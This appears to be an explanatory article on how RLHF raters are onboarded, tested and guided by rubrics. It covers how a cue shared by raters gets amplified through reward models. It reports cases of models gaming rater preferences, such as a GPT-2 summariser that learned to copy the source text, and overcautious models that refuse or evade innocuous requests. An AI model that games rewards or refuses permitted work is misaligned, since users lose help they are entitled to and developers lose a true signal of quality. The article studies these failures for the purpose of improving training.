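But some model-written rubrics reversed the verdict. In one case, a user wanted Java code that would convert every possible SQL database query into a MongoDB query. The experts' rubric required an answer to admit that covering every case was unrealistic and to state which cases it handled. The model-written rubric checked for particular programming tools and required complete coverage. A judge using it rejected an honest partial solution and accepted a worse one that claimed to handle everything.

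Safety pairs were especially affected by this kind of omission. When Gemini 3 Flash used one method of writing its own rubrics, it chose the preferred answer only 25.3% of the time, far below chance, compared with 91.3% when it used human-written rubrics. Model-written rubrics tended to leave out the requirement to refuse a harmful request, so an answer that did everything the user asked would pass more checks than a refusal.

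One method produced about 15 criteria per task, while most of the experts' rubrics had only four to six, but it still covered fewer than half of the experts' criteria. Adding more of the experts' own criteria raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two items to 85.3% with up to eight.

Human-written criteria can be disputed too. In another case, a user asked how much 120,000 in savings would grow to over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric required a request for the rate and no calculation based on a guess. Some users would probably prefer an estimate at 3% with the assumption stated. A rater following the rubric would have to reject that answer even if they agreed with those users.

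### Is the feature present, or is the rule broken?

Checklists often divide a judgment into factual questions, on the assumption that the answers together will give the right verdict. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this assumption in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023). They asked some people whether items had certain features, such as whether a dog in a photo looked aggressive. They showed other people a rule, such as a housing policy banning aggressive dogs, and asked whether each item broke it.

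The factual answers implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly. Machine learning models trained on the factual labels were also more likely to predict violations than models trained on people's judgments about the rule.

One possible reason is that people consider context and consequences when they know they are accusing someone of breaking a rule. A safety rater might truthfully answer yes to "Does this response describe how a weapon works?" but no to "Does this response break the weapons policy?" if the response is part of a history lesson. If the developer counts every yes to the first question as a violation, the trained model may refuse to discuss history that the policy allows.

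Factual questions are still useful when the developer wants to know what an answer contains. But if the developer will use the labels to decide what a model may say, at least some raters should see the policy and judge whether the answer breaks it.

### When rubrics are worth using

A rubric's main advantage is that people can examine it. A developer can point to the criterion behind a decision, and a rater can object that the criterion is wrong. Newcomers can learn the rubric without guessing what the designers want. In *RubricBench*, good criteria also helped people and models choose the preferred answer when the worse one was longer or looked more polished.

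The main danger is that raters stop giving weight to anything that isn't in the rubric. The route experiments suggest how this could happen. People taught partial return judged by the score so far, even though they often disagreed with that rule. Raters with an incomplete rubric might likewise notice a serious problem but leave it out of their verdict because no criterion covers it.

How much this matters probably depends on the task. Criteria work well for requirements that can be checked separately, such as a word limit, but less well when quality depends on how the parts of an answer fit together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no checks may not capture quality in subjective tasks such as creative writing. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' direct comparisons matched the intended order of quality much better than their rubric scores did.

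Even with a complete rubric, people can break an exact rule because a case resembles earlier examples. Clearer wording may increase agreement without improving judgment. A rubric can list the right criteria but not their relative importance, which leaves each rater to decide whether one serious failure outweighs several small successes.

A sensible compromise is to collect both rubric answers and an overall preference, much as Microsoft AI does. When a rater prefers the answer that did worse on the rubric, the developer can ask why, and may learn that the rubric lacks a criterion or that style swayed the rater. Some raters should give their overall preference first, because working through a checklist could influence it. No experiment described here has tested this arrangement, but it would at least let raters report something the rubric missed.

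Changing a rubric can also change how model judges score, though not always in the same way. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on student essays and on answers to instructions. For essays, adding examples and context and scoring each criterion separately usually brought GPT-4o's scores closer to human scores. On word choice in one set of essays, for example, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.44 to 0.55. For answers to instructions, separating the criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.17 to 0.46, but adding examples brought it only to 0.47. Examples sometimes made Llama's essay scores less like human ones. Only the models used the edited rubrics, so the study can't show whether people would respond similarly. A developer who improves a rubric for a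 model judge should test it separately on human raters.

### What raters believe about the system

Raters also form beliefs about the system they are judging, and those beliefs can change what they prefer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but if the car often makes mistakes, a rater who rewards the short road may be training it to drive off the cliff.

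They argue that raters should therefore judge an action by what the system will be able to do after training, instead of assuming perfect behaviour afterwards. They also calculate how much a mistaken belief can cost. Under simplified conditions, if a rater misjudges the value of one action by an amount δ, the trained system's expected score falls by at most:

δ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, misjudging an action by 1 point can lower the system's total reward by up to 10 points, because the system may repeat the bad choice many times.

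Simulations on a small grid with cliffs gave the argument some support. When the simulated agent moved at random half the time, it scored an average of −7.36 if the labels reflected its real ability and −8.45 if they assumed perfect movement. Labels that reflected its real ability gave the best result at three of the four error rates tested, but at an error rate of 10%, labels that assumed perfect movement did better.

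Dandekar and colleagues asked participants to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each of 15 pairs, both cars drove legally, but one saved time and the other drove more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw safe driving. The effect was small but statistically significant. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would have given the more cautious answers roughly two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so we can't tell from the study which video had the greater influence.

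The researchers excluded 113 of 259 participants through attention and quality checks, and their final analysis included 46 people per group. They analyzed only answers given with extreme confidence. The video could have affected people's confidence as well as their preferences, so this filter may have left different kinds of comparisons in each group. The result is reasonable evidence that one video can shift preferences, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

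Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation. Developers calibrate raters truthfully when they show them an unfiltered, representative sample of the current system's behaviour, including its failures. They manipulate raters when they select examples to create a false impression, for instance by hiding failures to get the labels they want. By this standard, showing only a crash would be manipulation if the car rarely crashed, even if the developer wanted raters to favour safety.

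A system's name and reputation can also create expectations. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models but sometimes described it as a stronger or weaker model. Before using it, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, versus 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The quality of people's work depended on the model they used, not on its description.

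Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data may measure raters' expectations at least as much as the model. Their experiment doesn't fully support that, because participants rated their overall impression of one model instead of choosing between two answers. But it gives developers a good reason to hide model names from raters, since a name can raise or lower someone's opinion of the same work.

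Developers can hide a model's name from raters and still tell them about its abilities when they matter. Raters can compare two finished summaries without knowing what the model usually does, but to decide whether an agent should attempt a risky change to a program, they need to know how often it makes mistakes. A representative sample of the agent's recent work would show this better than its name.

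## Why agreement with the answer key does not show good judgment

Developers usually judge onboarding by how often raters give the approved answers. This measures agreement, which is how often two sets of labels match. But developers need validity, which is how well the labels track the quality they are supposed to measure. A rater who picks the approved answers for the wrong reason can have high agreement but low validity.

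### How a shortcut passes a qualifying test

Suppose a developer wants raters to choose the more accurate of two answers. In the onboarding set, the longer answer is the approved one in 90% of pairs. In production, the longer answer is more accurate in only 60% of pairs. To qualify, a rater must match the key on at least 8 of 10 pairs from the onboarding set.

One rater ignores accuracy and always picks the longer answer. The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting 8, 9 or 10 right:

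45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.19 + 0.39 + 0.35 = 0.93

This rater passes 93% of the time but gets only 60% of the paid work right, ten points better than tossing a coin. A second rater reads both answers carefully and is right 85% of the time on any kind of pair.

| Rater | Chance of passing with 8 of 10 | Chance of passing with 40 of 50 | Right in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the longer answer | 93% | 99% | 60% |
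| Reads for accuracy | 82% | 88% | 85% |

The worse rater is more likely to qualify. A longer test reduces the role of luck, but it still rewards choosing the longer answer. Changing the items would help more. If the longer answer were the approved one in only half of the pairs, the first rater would pass the ten-item test about 5% of the time.

Gold items from the same source won't expose the problem later, because the rater will keep getting about 90% of them right. Comparing raters won't expose it either, because two people who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair, including the 40% they both get wrong. They would score a perfect 1 even on statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa.

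A majority vote also cannot correct an error that all the raters share. With 25 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time if they err independently, but only 60% of the time if they all use this shortcut.

### Clearer rules can increase agreement alone

People agree much more when they have detailed rules. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions.

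| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no real difference. People who had it agreed 73% of the time, but the two figures in that row imply about 68% agreement by chance. The posts they disagreed about also didn't differ systematically from those the first group disagreed about, which suggests they were still using their own ideas of hate speech. A developer who gives raters a one-line definition of "harmful" shouldn't assume the raters now share a standard.

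Röttger and colleagues distinguish two purposes for labels. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief that the designers have written down, such as a company's content policy, so disagreement shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own views so that the designers can learn how opinions differ. Disagreement may then be the most useful result, though the designers still have to separate real differences of opinion from carelessness.

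Even in prescriptive work, high agreement shows only that people are applying the same rule. If the guidelines had defined a hateful post as one containing a question mark, raters would have agreed almost perfectly, but their labels would not have reliably identified hateful posts.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) compared how well model judges agreed with each other and with an outside standard. The panel consisted of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Han and Kim divided rubrics into small criteria and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. A model then rewrote those criteria more clearly, sometimes adding examples of a pass and a fail. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random, in the same way. Han and Kim used human ratings only to check the results.

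On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 with the original rubric to 0.646 with the clarified one, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the control edits, agreement was 0.572. But the correlation between the panel's scores and the human experts' ratings did not improve. It was 0.501 with the original rubric and 0.494 with the clarified one, a difference that could easily be chance. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, clarifying the rubric had no reliable effect on agreement among the judges or on correlation with the experts.

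Han and Kim suggest that the editor may have resolved an ambiguity without knowing which meaning the experts intended. For example, "covers the important points" could mean that a summary should mention every main event or that it should focus on the central one. A rewrite that specifies either meaning will make the judges agree, but possibly on the wrong meaning.

These results do not rule out a small gain or loss in agreement with the experts. The editor and three of the five judges were Anthropic's Claude models, so the edits may have suited those judges especially well.

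No human raters used the clarified rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to them. People can ask the designers what a criterion means, and the designers' worked examples may show which meaning they intended. But even with human raters, if agreement rises after a developer rewrites a rubric, the developer still has to find out whether the raters' judgments improved. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using the original instructions or a small set of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

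### Did the raters learn, or did the test select them?

A qualifying test can change a project's labels without teaching the raters anything. Suppose 100 people apply to be raters. Half favour long answers and match the key 90% of the time, while the other half care less about length and match it 70% of the time. They all take the 8-out-of-10 test and receive no feedback.

About 46 people from the first half pass, but only 19 from the second. The share who favour long answers rises from 50% of applicants to 71% of qualified raters, and average agreement with the key rises from 80% to 84%. A developer who compared the two groups might mistake this change for learning.

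To choose raters for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' answers with their own on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and ranking model outputs. They looked for roughly 75% agreement on each task and an average score of 6 out of 7 for written responses to sensitive prompts. These cut-offs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively, also considering the topics and cultural groups for which candidates felt able to identify sensitive text.

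The researchers also hired a second group through the same vendors without a screening test. These unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters, and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. So screening wasn't necessary for high agreement. It may still have been useful, because it was partly meant to find people who could spot harmful content, which overall agreement doesn't measure. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random.

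Meta set a stricter standard for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models. Candidates first took a test of grammar, reading and writing. On the second test, which included questions on sensitive topics and answer ranking, they had to agree with Meta's criteria 80% of the time. On the third, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. Finally, they wrote responses to at least six prompts and needed an average score above 4. Meta describes those who succeeded as having "passed the training", although all four steps were tests.

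On the third test, a modest difference in taste could have a large effect on who got hired. Someone who agreed with Meta's team 90% of the time would have about an 81% chance of passing, compared with about 23% for someone who agreed 80% of the time. It is unclear whether preference raters took these tests. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data, linked the tests to the people who wrote example answers and found no related information in Meta's follow-up work.

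*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Tencent and two Chinese universities, describes a process that both selects and teaches raters. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports. Each first judged 20 practice pairs, had to match the authors' answers on at least 80% of them, and then had to pass a debrief with the lead annotator. In production, 5% of each batch were gold pairs, and raters who fell below 80% on these had to stop and retrain.

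The gold pairs came from the same set as the practice pairs, so raters who remembered discussing a pair could give the approved answer without judging it again. The guidelines also don't give the number of candidates who failed, so it's impossible to tell how much the procedure changed raters' judgments and how much it only screened out candidates.

Lv and colleagues say the calibration was meant to give raters a common understanding of four criteria without enforcing a single taste. They set no fixed weights because they wanted to learn how people trade the criteria off, though they gave an order of priority for when the criteria conflicted. But raters had to match enough of the answer key's verdicts to pass, so someone who understood all four criteria perfectly could still fail because they cared more about completeness than Lv and colleagues did.

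*HPSv3* (2025) collected preferences between AI-generated images. To take part, people had to give the approved answer on 16 of 20 pairs labelled by professional artists. The paper says it imposed no fixed standard during the main task because taste is subjective, but the entry test had already favoured people whose taste resembled the artists'.

Developers can also choose which labels to keep after collecting them. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had several people score each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three scores that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If five people gave scores of −3, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the dataset would keep 2, 2 and 3 and exclude the scores from the two people who preferred the first answer.

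Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 out of 1, which they credit to strict recruitment, removing weak raters and this filtering. The number therefore reflects agreement in the labels that were kept more than how much people agreed initially. Filtering can also change verdicts. In one case, dropping inconsistent raters flipped the majority view on whether some prompts were harmful.

A simple safeguard is to report results with and without the excluded raters. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) did this after a separate team excluded one of its document graders. Restoring that grader's 14 reviews moved the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. A large change was unlikely because there were 933 other reviews, but the comparison shows that this exclusion didn't produce the finding.

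### How contested judgments enter the key

Some answers in the key reflect one view on questions where reasonable people disagree, so when a test selects people for agreeing with the key, it matters whose views the key contains.

When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told raters to do the reverse. When a user asked for something harmful, a rater who chose the more helpful answer could be right during training and wrong during evaluation, even though only OpenAI's priorities had changed.

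Instructions can also settle a question by preventing raters from judging it. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference told people to flag and skip requests for unsafe content, whatever the user's intent. One example was a novelist asking what ingredients a hero could use to build a makeshift bomb. Many people might find this request reasonable and think a careful answer could satisfy it, but raters could not record that view because flagged prompts received no rating. The dataset's makers adopted the rule so they could release the data without unsafe material.

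Because companies rarely publish such instructions, the public sometimes learns about this work from leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes leaked internal documents showing that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. The chats can include sensitive personal information. People disagree about whether raters should see such conversations at all, and a company has to settle that question before it writes instructions for judging them.

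People can challenge written guidelines, as Röttger and colleagues point out, but not a secret answer key. Even the raters may not know that an approved answer reflects a company decision unless someone tells them why it was approved.

### When raters should learn the designers' answers

Whether it is a problem for raters to adopt the designers' views depends on why the developer wants the ratings. The philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning their decisions count because the raters represent the public.

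The table applies these roles to onboarding, using Coyne's examples of questions that suit each one.

| Rater's role | Suitable question | Effect of training raters towards the designers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Proper |
| Giving evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | Harmful where the designers are wrong |
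| Giving evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain words from popular music? | Self-defeating |
| Holding authority as representatives | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Self-defeating |

If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, the designers may freely correct and overrule them, and an answer key is the right standard. But the test items still have to resemble the ones raters will see in production. Otherwise, a rater who has learned to pick the longer answer will match the designers on the practice items and depart from them later, and the developer won't even get copies of its own judgments.

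Questions of fact are different because the designers may know less than the rater. Suppose a pharmacist marks a dosage as dangerous, but the key wrongly approves it. If feedback treats the designers' opinion as fact and persuades the pharmacist to accept the dosage next time, the developer loses the expert knowledge it paid for. The pharmacist may still need to learn how to use the rating form, and can benefit from a key checked against reliable medical sources.

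When the developer wants to know what a community thinks, correcting raters towards the designers' view removes the information the developer needs. If 40% of people find a lyric offensive and the designers don't, a test that marks "offensive" as wrong will lead some of those people to change their answers and disqualify others. The developer will then underestimate how many people object. Coyne advises against using either gold items or agreement between raters to check this kind of work. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a community requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, far more than the three to five common in preference data.

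Raters need still more independence if their decisions are to have authority. Coyne compares these raters to a small legislature, whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees. To have this authority, the group must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must agree to be bound by its decisions. Choosing people because they share the designers' views, training them on the designers' worked examples and overruling them when they disagree all undermine their independence.

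Raters work for the developer, which writes the questions and can end the project, so an obvious objection is that they have no authority. Coyne replies that organisations can give away some of their power, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. This shows that raters could have authority, but not that many do, and Coyne acknowledges that developers seldom consent to it explicitly. In jury learning, one of Coyne's examples, the person building the system decides which groups count and in what proportion, and so keeps much of the power.

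Raters in the last two roles still need onboarding, because they have to understand the question and read the answers. A developer can check this without testing their opinions. In the training phase of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and raters had to pass at least 85% of these tests before a queue of work could move to production. Such tests can exclude raters who aren't reading while keeping careful readers who disagree with the designers.

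The roles overlap with the two kinds of annotation that Röttger and colleagues describe, since extending the designers' judgment is prescriptive and reporting a community's views is descriptive. Raters with authority must also give their own views, but the developer has to act on those views as well as record them. Providing evidence about facts fits neither category neatly, because the pharmacist should not copy the designers' belief about the dose or report a personal feeling about it.

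### When a project mixes the roles

Many projects ask raters to do several of these things at once. Coyne treats InstructGPT mainly as a case of extending the designers' judgment, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". But the screening also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify. Coyne sees this as inconsistent because it treats the candidates as independent sources of evidence.

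Coyne allows that designers may themselves want to follow an outside standard. On a more charitable reading, Ouyang and colleagues had this aim, since they said they wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. If so, it made sense to look for people who understood those preferences, but not to test them against the researchers' own labels. A candidate who recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would lose marks for having the knowledge they wanted.

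Vague questions cause a related problem. If the instructions ask which answer is less harmful, one rater may try to guess the company's policy, another may think about likely consequences and a third may consider what most people would say. Coyne suggests that these different readings may partly explain the low agreement in many projects. Drilling everyone on the answer key would make the labels more uniform by training all three raters to answer as the designers would, whether or not the developer intended that.

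Treating agreement with the answer key as independent judgment can also mislead the public about who is responsible for a model's behavior. A company might say that independent experts or ordinary people decided how its model should behave, after selecting and training them to reproduce the company's answers. If the model then caused harm, the company would appear to share responsibility with people who had little influence.

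Coyne proposes dividing the work into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. A developer could then correct raters freely on the assistant's tone, test them against verified answers on medicine, and leave their opinions about offensive language uncorrected. This is difficult with a single question about overall preference because tone, accuracy and offensiveness all affect the same choice, so one answer key has to cover all three.

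Separate questions would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each answer counts in training. If an accurate response offends many people, the developer has to decide which result should count more. Coyne points out that this raises the same problem again, because the developer could decide alone, look for evidence about the right balance, or let representatives of the public decide.

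## How a shared shortcut passes into the reward model and the trained model

Raters' labels affect users indirectly, by training the reward model that is then used to train the policy. Random mistakes mostly weaken what the reward model learns, but a shortcut that many raters share can pass through both steps. Its effects can then be far more common in the trained model's answers than the shortcut was among the raters.

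### How choices become rewards

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two outputs' rewards into the chance that a rater chooses the first:

Chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the same logistic function as in the model of cues and weights. Training runs it backwards, from choices to rewards. If raters choose A with probability p, the formula fits only when

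r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90% preference gives 2.20.

Real reward models can follow this formula closely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that score differences from Anthropic's helpfulness reward model were good predictors of how often crowdworkers chose each reply. A reward model that predicts raters this well will also reproduce their habits.

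Suppose careful raters choose the more accurate of two answers 90% of the time, but 40% of the labels are random. The more accurate answer then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time, and its reward advantage falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The reward for accuracy is too small, but the more accurate answer still scores higher, and two equally accurate answers still score the same.

Random errors do more harm when they affect some qualities more than others. Judging accuracy takes careful reading, so tired raters will probably make more mistakes about accuracy than about tone. The reward for accuracy then shrinks more than the reward for tone, so tone counts for relatively more.

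Now suppose that one rater in five always picks the output with a certain cue, such as a bulleted list, while the others are indifferent between outputs of equal quality. The output with the cue wins

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

of the time, and the cue earns a reward of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Four raters in five don't care about the cue, but the reward model pays for it anyway.

Majority votes reduce random errors but increase the effect of the shared shortcut. The table shows what happens if the developer draws five raters at random for each pair and trains only on their majority choice.

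| Problem | What the reward model learns to favour | One rater per pair | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of labels are coin tosses | The more accurate answer | Wins 74%, reward 1.05 | Wins 89%, reward 2.05 |
| One rater in five follows a cue | The answer with the cue | Wins 60%, reward 0.41 | Wins 68%, reward 0.77 |

The cue can also outweigh real differences in quality. If the other raters choose the better answer 55% of the time and the worse answer has the cue, the worse one wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 56% of the time. With these raters, the cue reverses the result whenever the others would choose the better answer less than 62.5% of the time, and many comparisons are that close.

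A cue can earn a reward even when no rater uses it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains that when a reward doesn't fully specify the behaviour a developer wants, a model can optimise any feature correlated with it. If the accurate answers in a dataset usually have bullet points, careful raters will usually choose bulleted answers. A reward model that can't check the facts may then reward the bullet points.

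### How a small reward becomes a common habit

A number called β sets how strongly training penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

new probability of an output ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose 20% of the starting model's outputs have the cue, and the cue is unrelated to quality. The odds that an output has the cue are then 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^(0.405 / β).

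| β | Odds multiplied by | Outputs with the cue after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 94% |

At the lowest setting, a cue that one rater in five habitually favored appears in nearly all of the model's answers. Raters preferred the cue at most 60% of the time, but training optimizes the policy for as much reward as the penalty allows, not for matching the raters' rate, and using the cue raises the reward with little penalty.

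The formula gives the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model on a known reward, and it was still well short of the optimum after two million outputs, although longer training closed most of the gap. But real penalties can be much weaker than those in the table. Bai and colleagues set theirs at 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary. With a penalty that weak, the length of training probably limits the spread of a cue more than the penalty does.

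New comparisons of the trained model's outputs may not expose the problem. When 20% of outputs have the cue, 32% of random pairs contain one output with it and one without, but this share falls to about 12% when 94% of outputs have it. Raters who dislike the cue or don't care about it then have few chances to show this.

### The model that learned to copy

The best-documented case is the project by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, which led to the stricter rater training of 2020. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each dataset, raters working through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times.

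The written instructions were only a few lines long and didn't mention copying. They called for useful summaries that stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. Raters were to penalise information that wasn't in the source and, for news, quotations that didn't appear there word for word.

The researchers also supplied about 100 example comparisons. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, then collected items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these items into the freelancers' work to test them, and removed freelancers who did badly. Scale therefore judged the freelancers mainly by how well they matched other raters, with only occasional checks against the researchers' own answers.

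| Result | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred the model's summary to the human-written one | 96% | 84% |
| Raters preferred the source's first three sentences to the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Sentences the starting model copied whole | 4% | 8% |
| Sentences the trained model copied whole | 71% | 98% |
| Trained model's summaries that the researchers judged accurate | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

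When a Reddit post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello", the trained model almost always skipped the greeting and copied from later in the post. But the starting model also skipped greetings, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the reward model had learned to do anything more than reward copying.

Raters liked the first three sentences of the source as much as the model's summaries, so the preference rates are less impressive than they look. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers wrote that they disagreed with the raters and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

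Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The starting model's summaries were accurate in only 6 of 30 cases on each dataset, but the sentences it copied were usually true. Raters who carefully followed the instructions, without taking any shortcut, would therefore have chosen many copied summaries, and training would have made copying more common.

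The other explanation is that raters checked for copying because it was quick. Finding a sentence in the source takes much less time than checking every claim in a paraphrase. OpenAI's announcement describes the heuristic as "if the summary copies, then select it".

The shortcut helps explain why accurate human-written summaries also lost. Another possible explanation is that copied sentences contained more detail, and the comparisons didn't separate copying from detail. Both explanations could be true if raters started looking for copying because they had noticed that copied summaries were usually accurate.

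The agreement figures are also consistent with a shared shortcut. The researchers checked 100 questions per task and measured how often two people chose the same option out of four.

| Pair of people | Summarising Reddit posts | Choosing the happiest continuation of a story |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 46% | 38% |
| A rater and a researcher | 38% | 44% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 62% |

Random choices would match 25% of the time. On the story task, raters matched the researchers slightly more often than they matched each other, as they would if they shared the researchers' standard but applied it carelessly. On summaries, they matched each other more often, which suggests a standard of their own. The margins of error are as large as five points, so this is a hint and no more. (The main text of the paper gives different figures for raters and researchers, which appear to be the figures for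 two raters.)

None of this shows that onboarding taught raters to choose copied summaries. The researchers didn't compare different instructions or examples, and they didn't report how often the approved answer in Scale's test items was a copied one. Raters paid to work quickly could have found the shortcut on their own. Either way, onboarding clearly failed to prevent it. Coyne counts this project among those that use raters to extend the designers' judgment. By that standard the project failed, even though raters who favoured copying broke no written rule.

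The researchers noticed the problem late for two reasons. They were collecting labels while the model trained and needed answers within about 30 minutes, which made quality control difficult. They also used raters from the same company to evaluate the finished model. They called this "perilous" because a high score from those raters shows only that the model has learned what they like.

The starting model also affected the result. When the researchers started with a GPT-2 model already trained to imitate human summaries, feedback training raised copying only from 3% to 6% of sentences on Reddit posts and from 16% to 30% on news. Raters preferred the model that copied more, choosing it 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news. The effect of a shared shortcut therefore depends on what the model already tends to write.

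A coding mistake in the story task showed how clearly an instruction to raters can come through in a trained model. Raters had been told to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward but left the model fluent, so training favoured the text raters would have liked least. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

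### Evasive answers at Anthropic

Anthropic ran into a related problem in 2022, when Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies and, at each turn, to choose the more harmful of two replies. The workers mostly decided for themselves what counted as harmful. The researchers then treated the less harmful reply as the better one when they trained the reward model.

Some of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the models too hard on harmlessness and not enough on helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well for harmlessness, and it is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise a sensitive request.

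The task's design made it hard for the model to learn better replies. Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the data rarely contained thoughtful responses to harmful requests. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. They recommended that other developers ask raters to choose the best reply instead of the worst.

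Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, put more of the blame on raters' choices, writing that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. For a new round of tests, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The model trained for harmlessness now had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful. Its harmlessness rating also fell late in training, and the researchers suspected it was becoming more evasive. If they were right, the model was still moving towards the evasiveness that the old labels rewarded, even though the researchers had now told raters to mark it down.

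Anthropic used the new instructions only to compare models, not to train them. The reward model for its human-trained assistant still learned from the old labels, and the new assistant that was "virtually never evasive" learned harmlessness from an AI's judgments, which followed a list of written principles. The raters also changed, from workers on Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk to workers from Surge AI, so the new instructions may not account for all of the change in ratings.

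The two papers also support different accounts of the original problem. Crowdworkers may have preferred evasive replies, or they may have judged harm correctly on a task that gave the reward model no good alternatives to learn from. New onboarding would help in the first case but not much in the second.

### What OpenAI's instructions left out

OpenAI reported a more general version of this problem in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). After feedback training, GPT-4 still sometimes behaved badly on prompts where "instructions to labelers were underspecified". An early version also became too cautious, refusing innocuous requests and hedging excessively. The report doesn't give rates or trace any specific behaviour to a gap in the instructions, so the link between them is OpenAI's diagnosis rather than a measured result.

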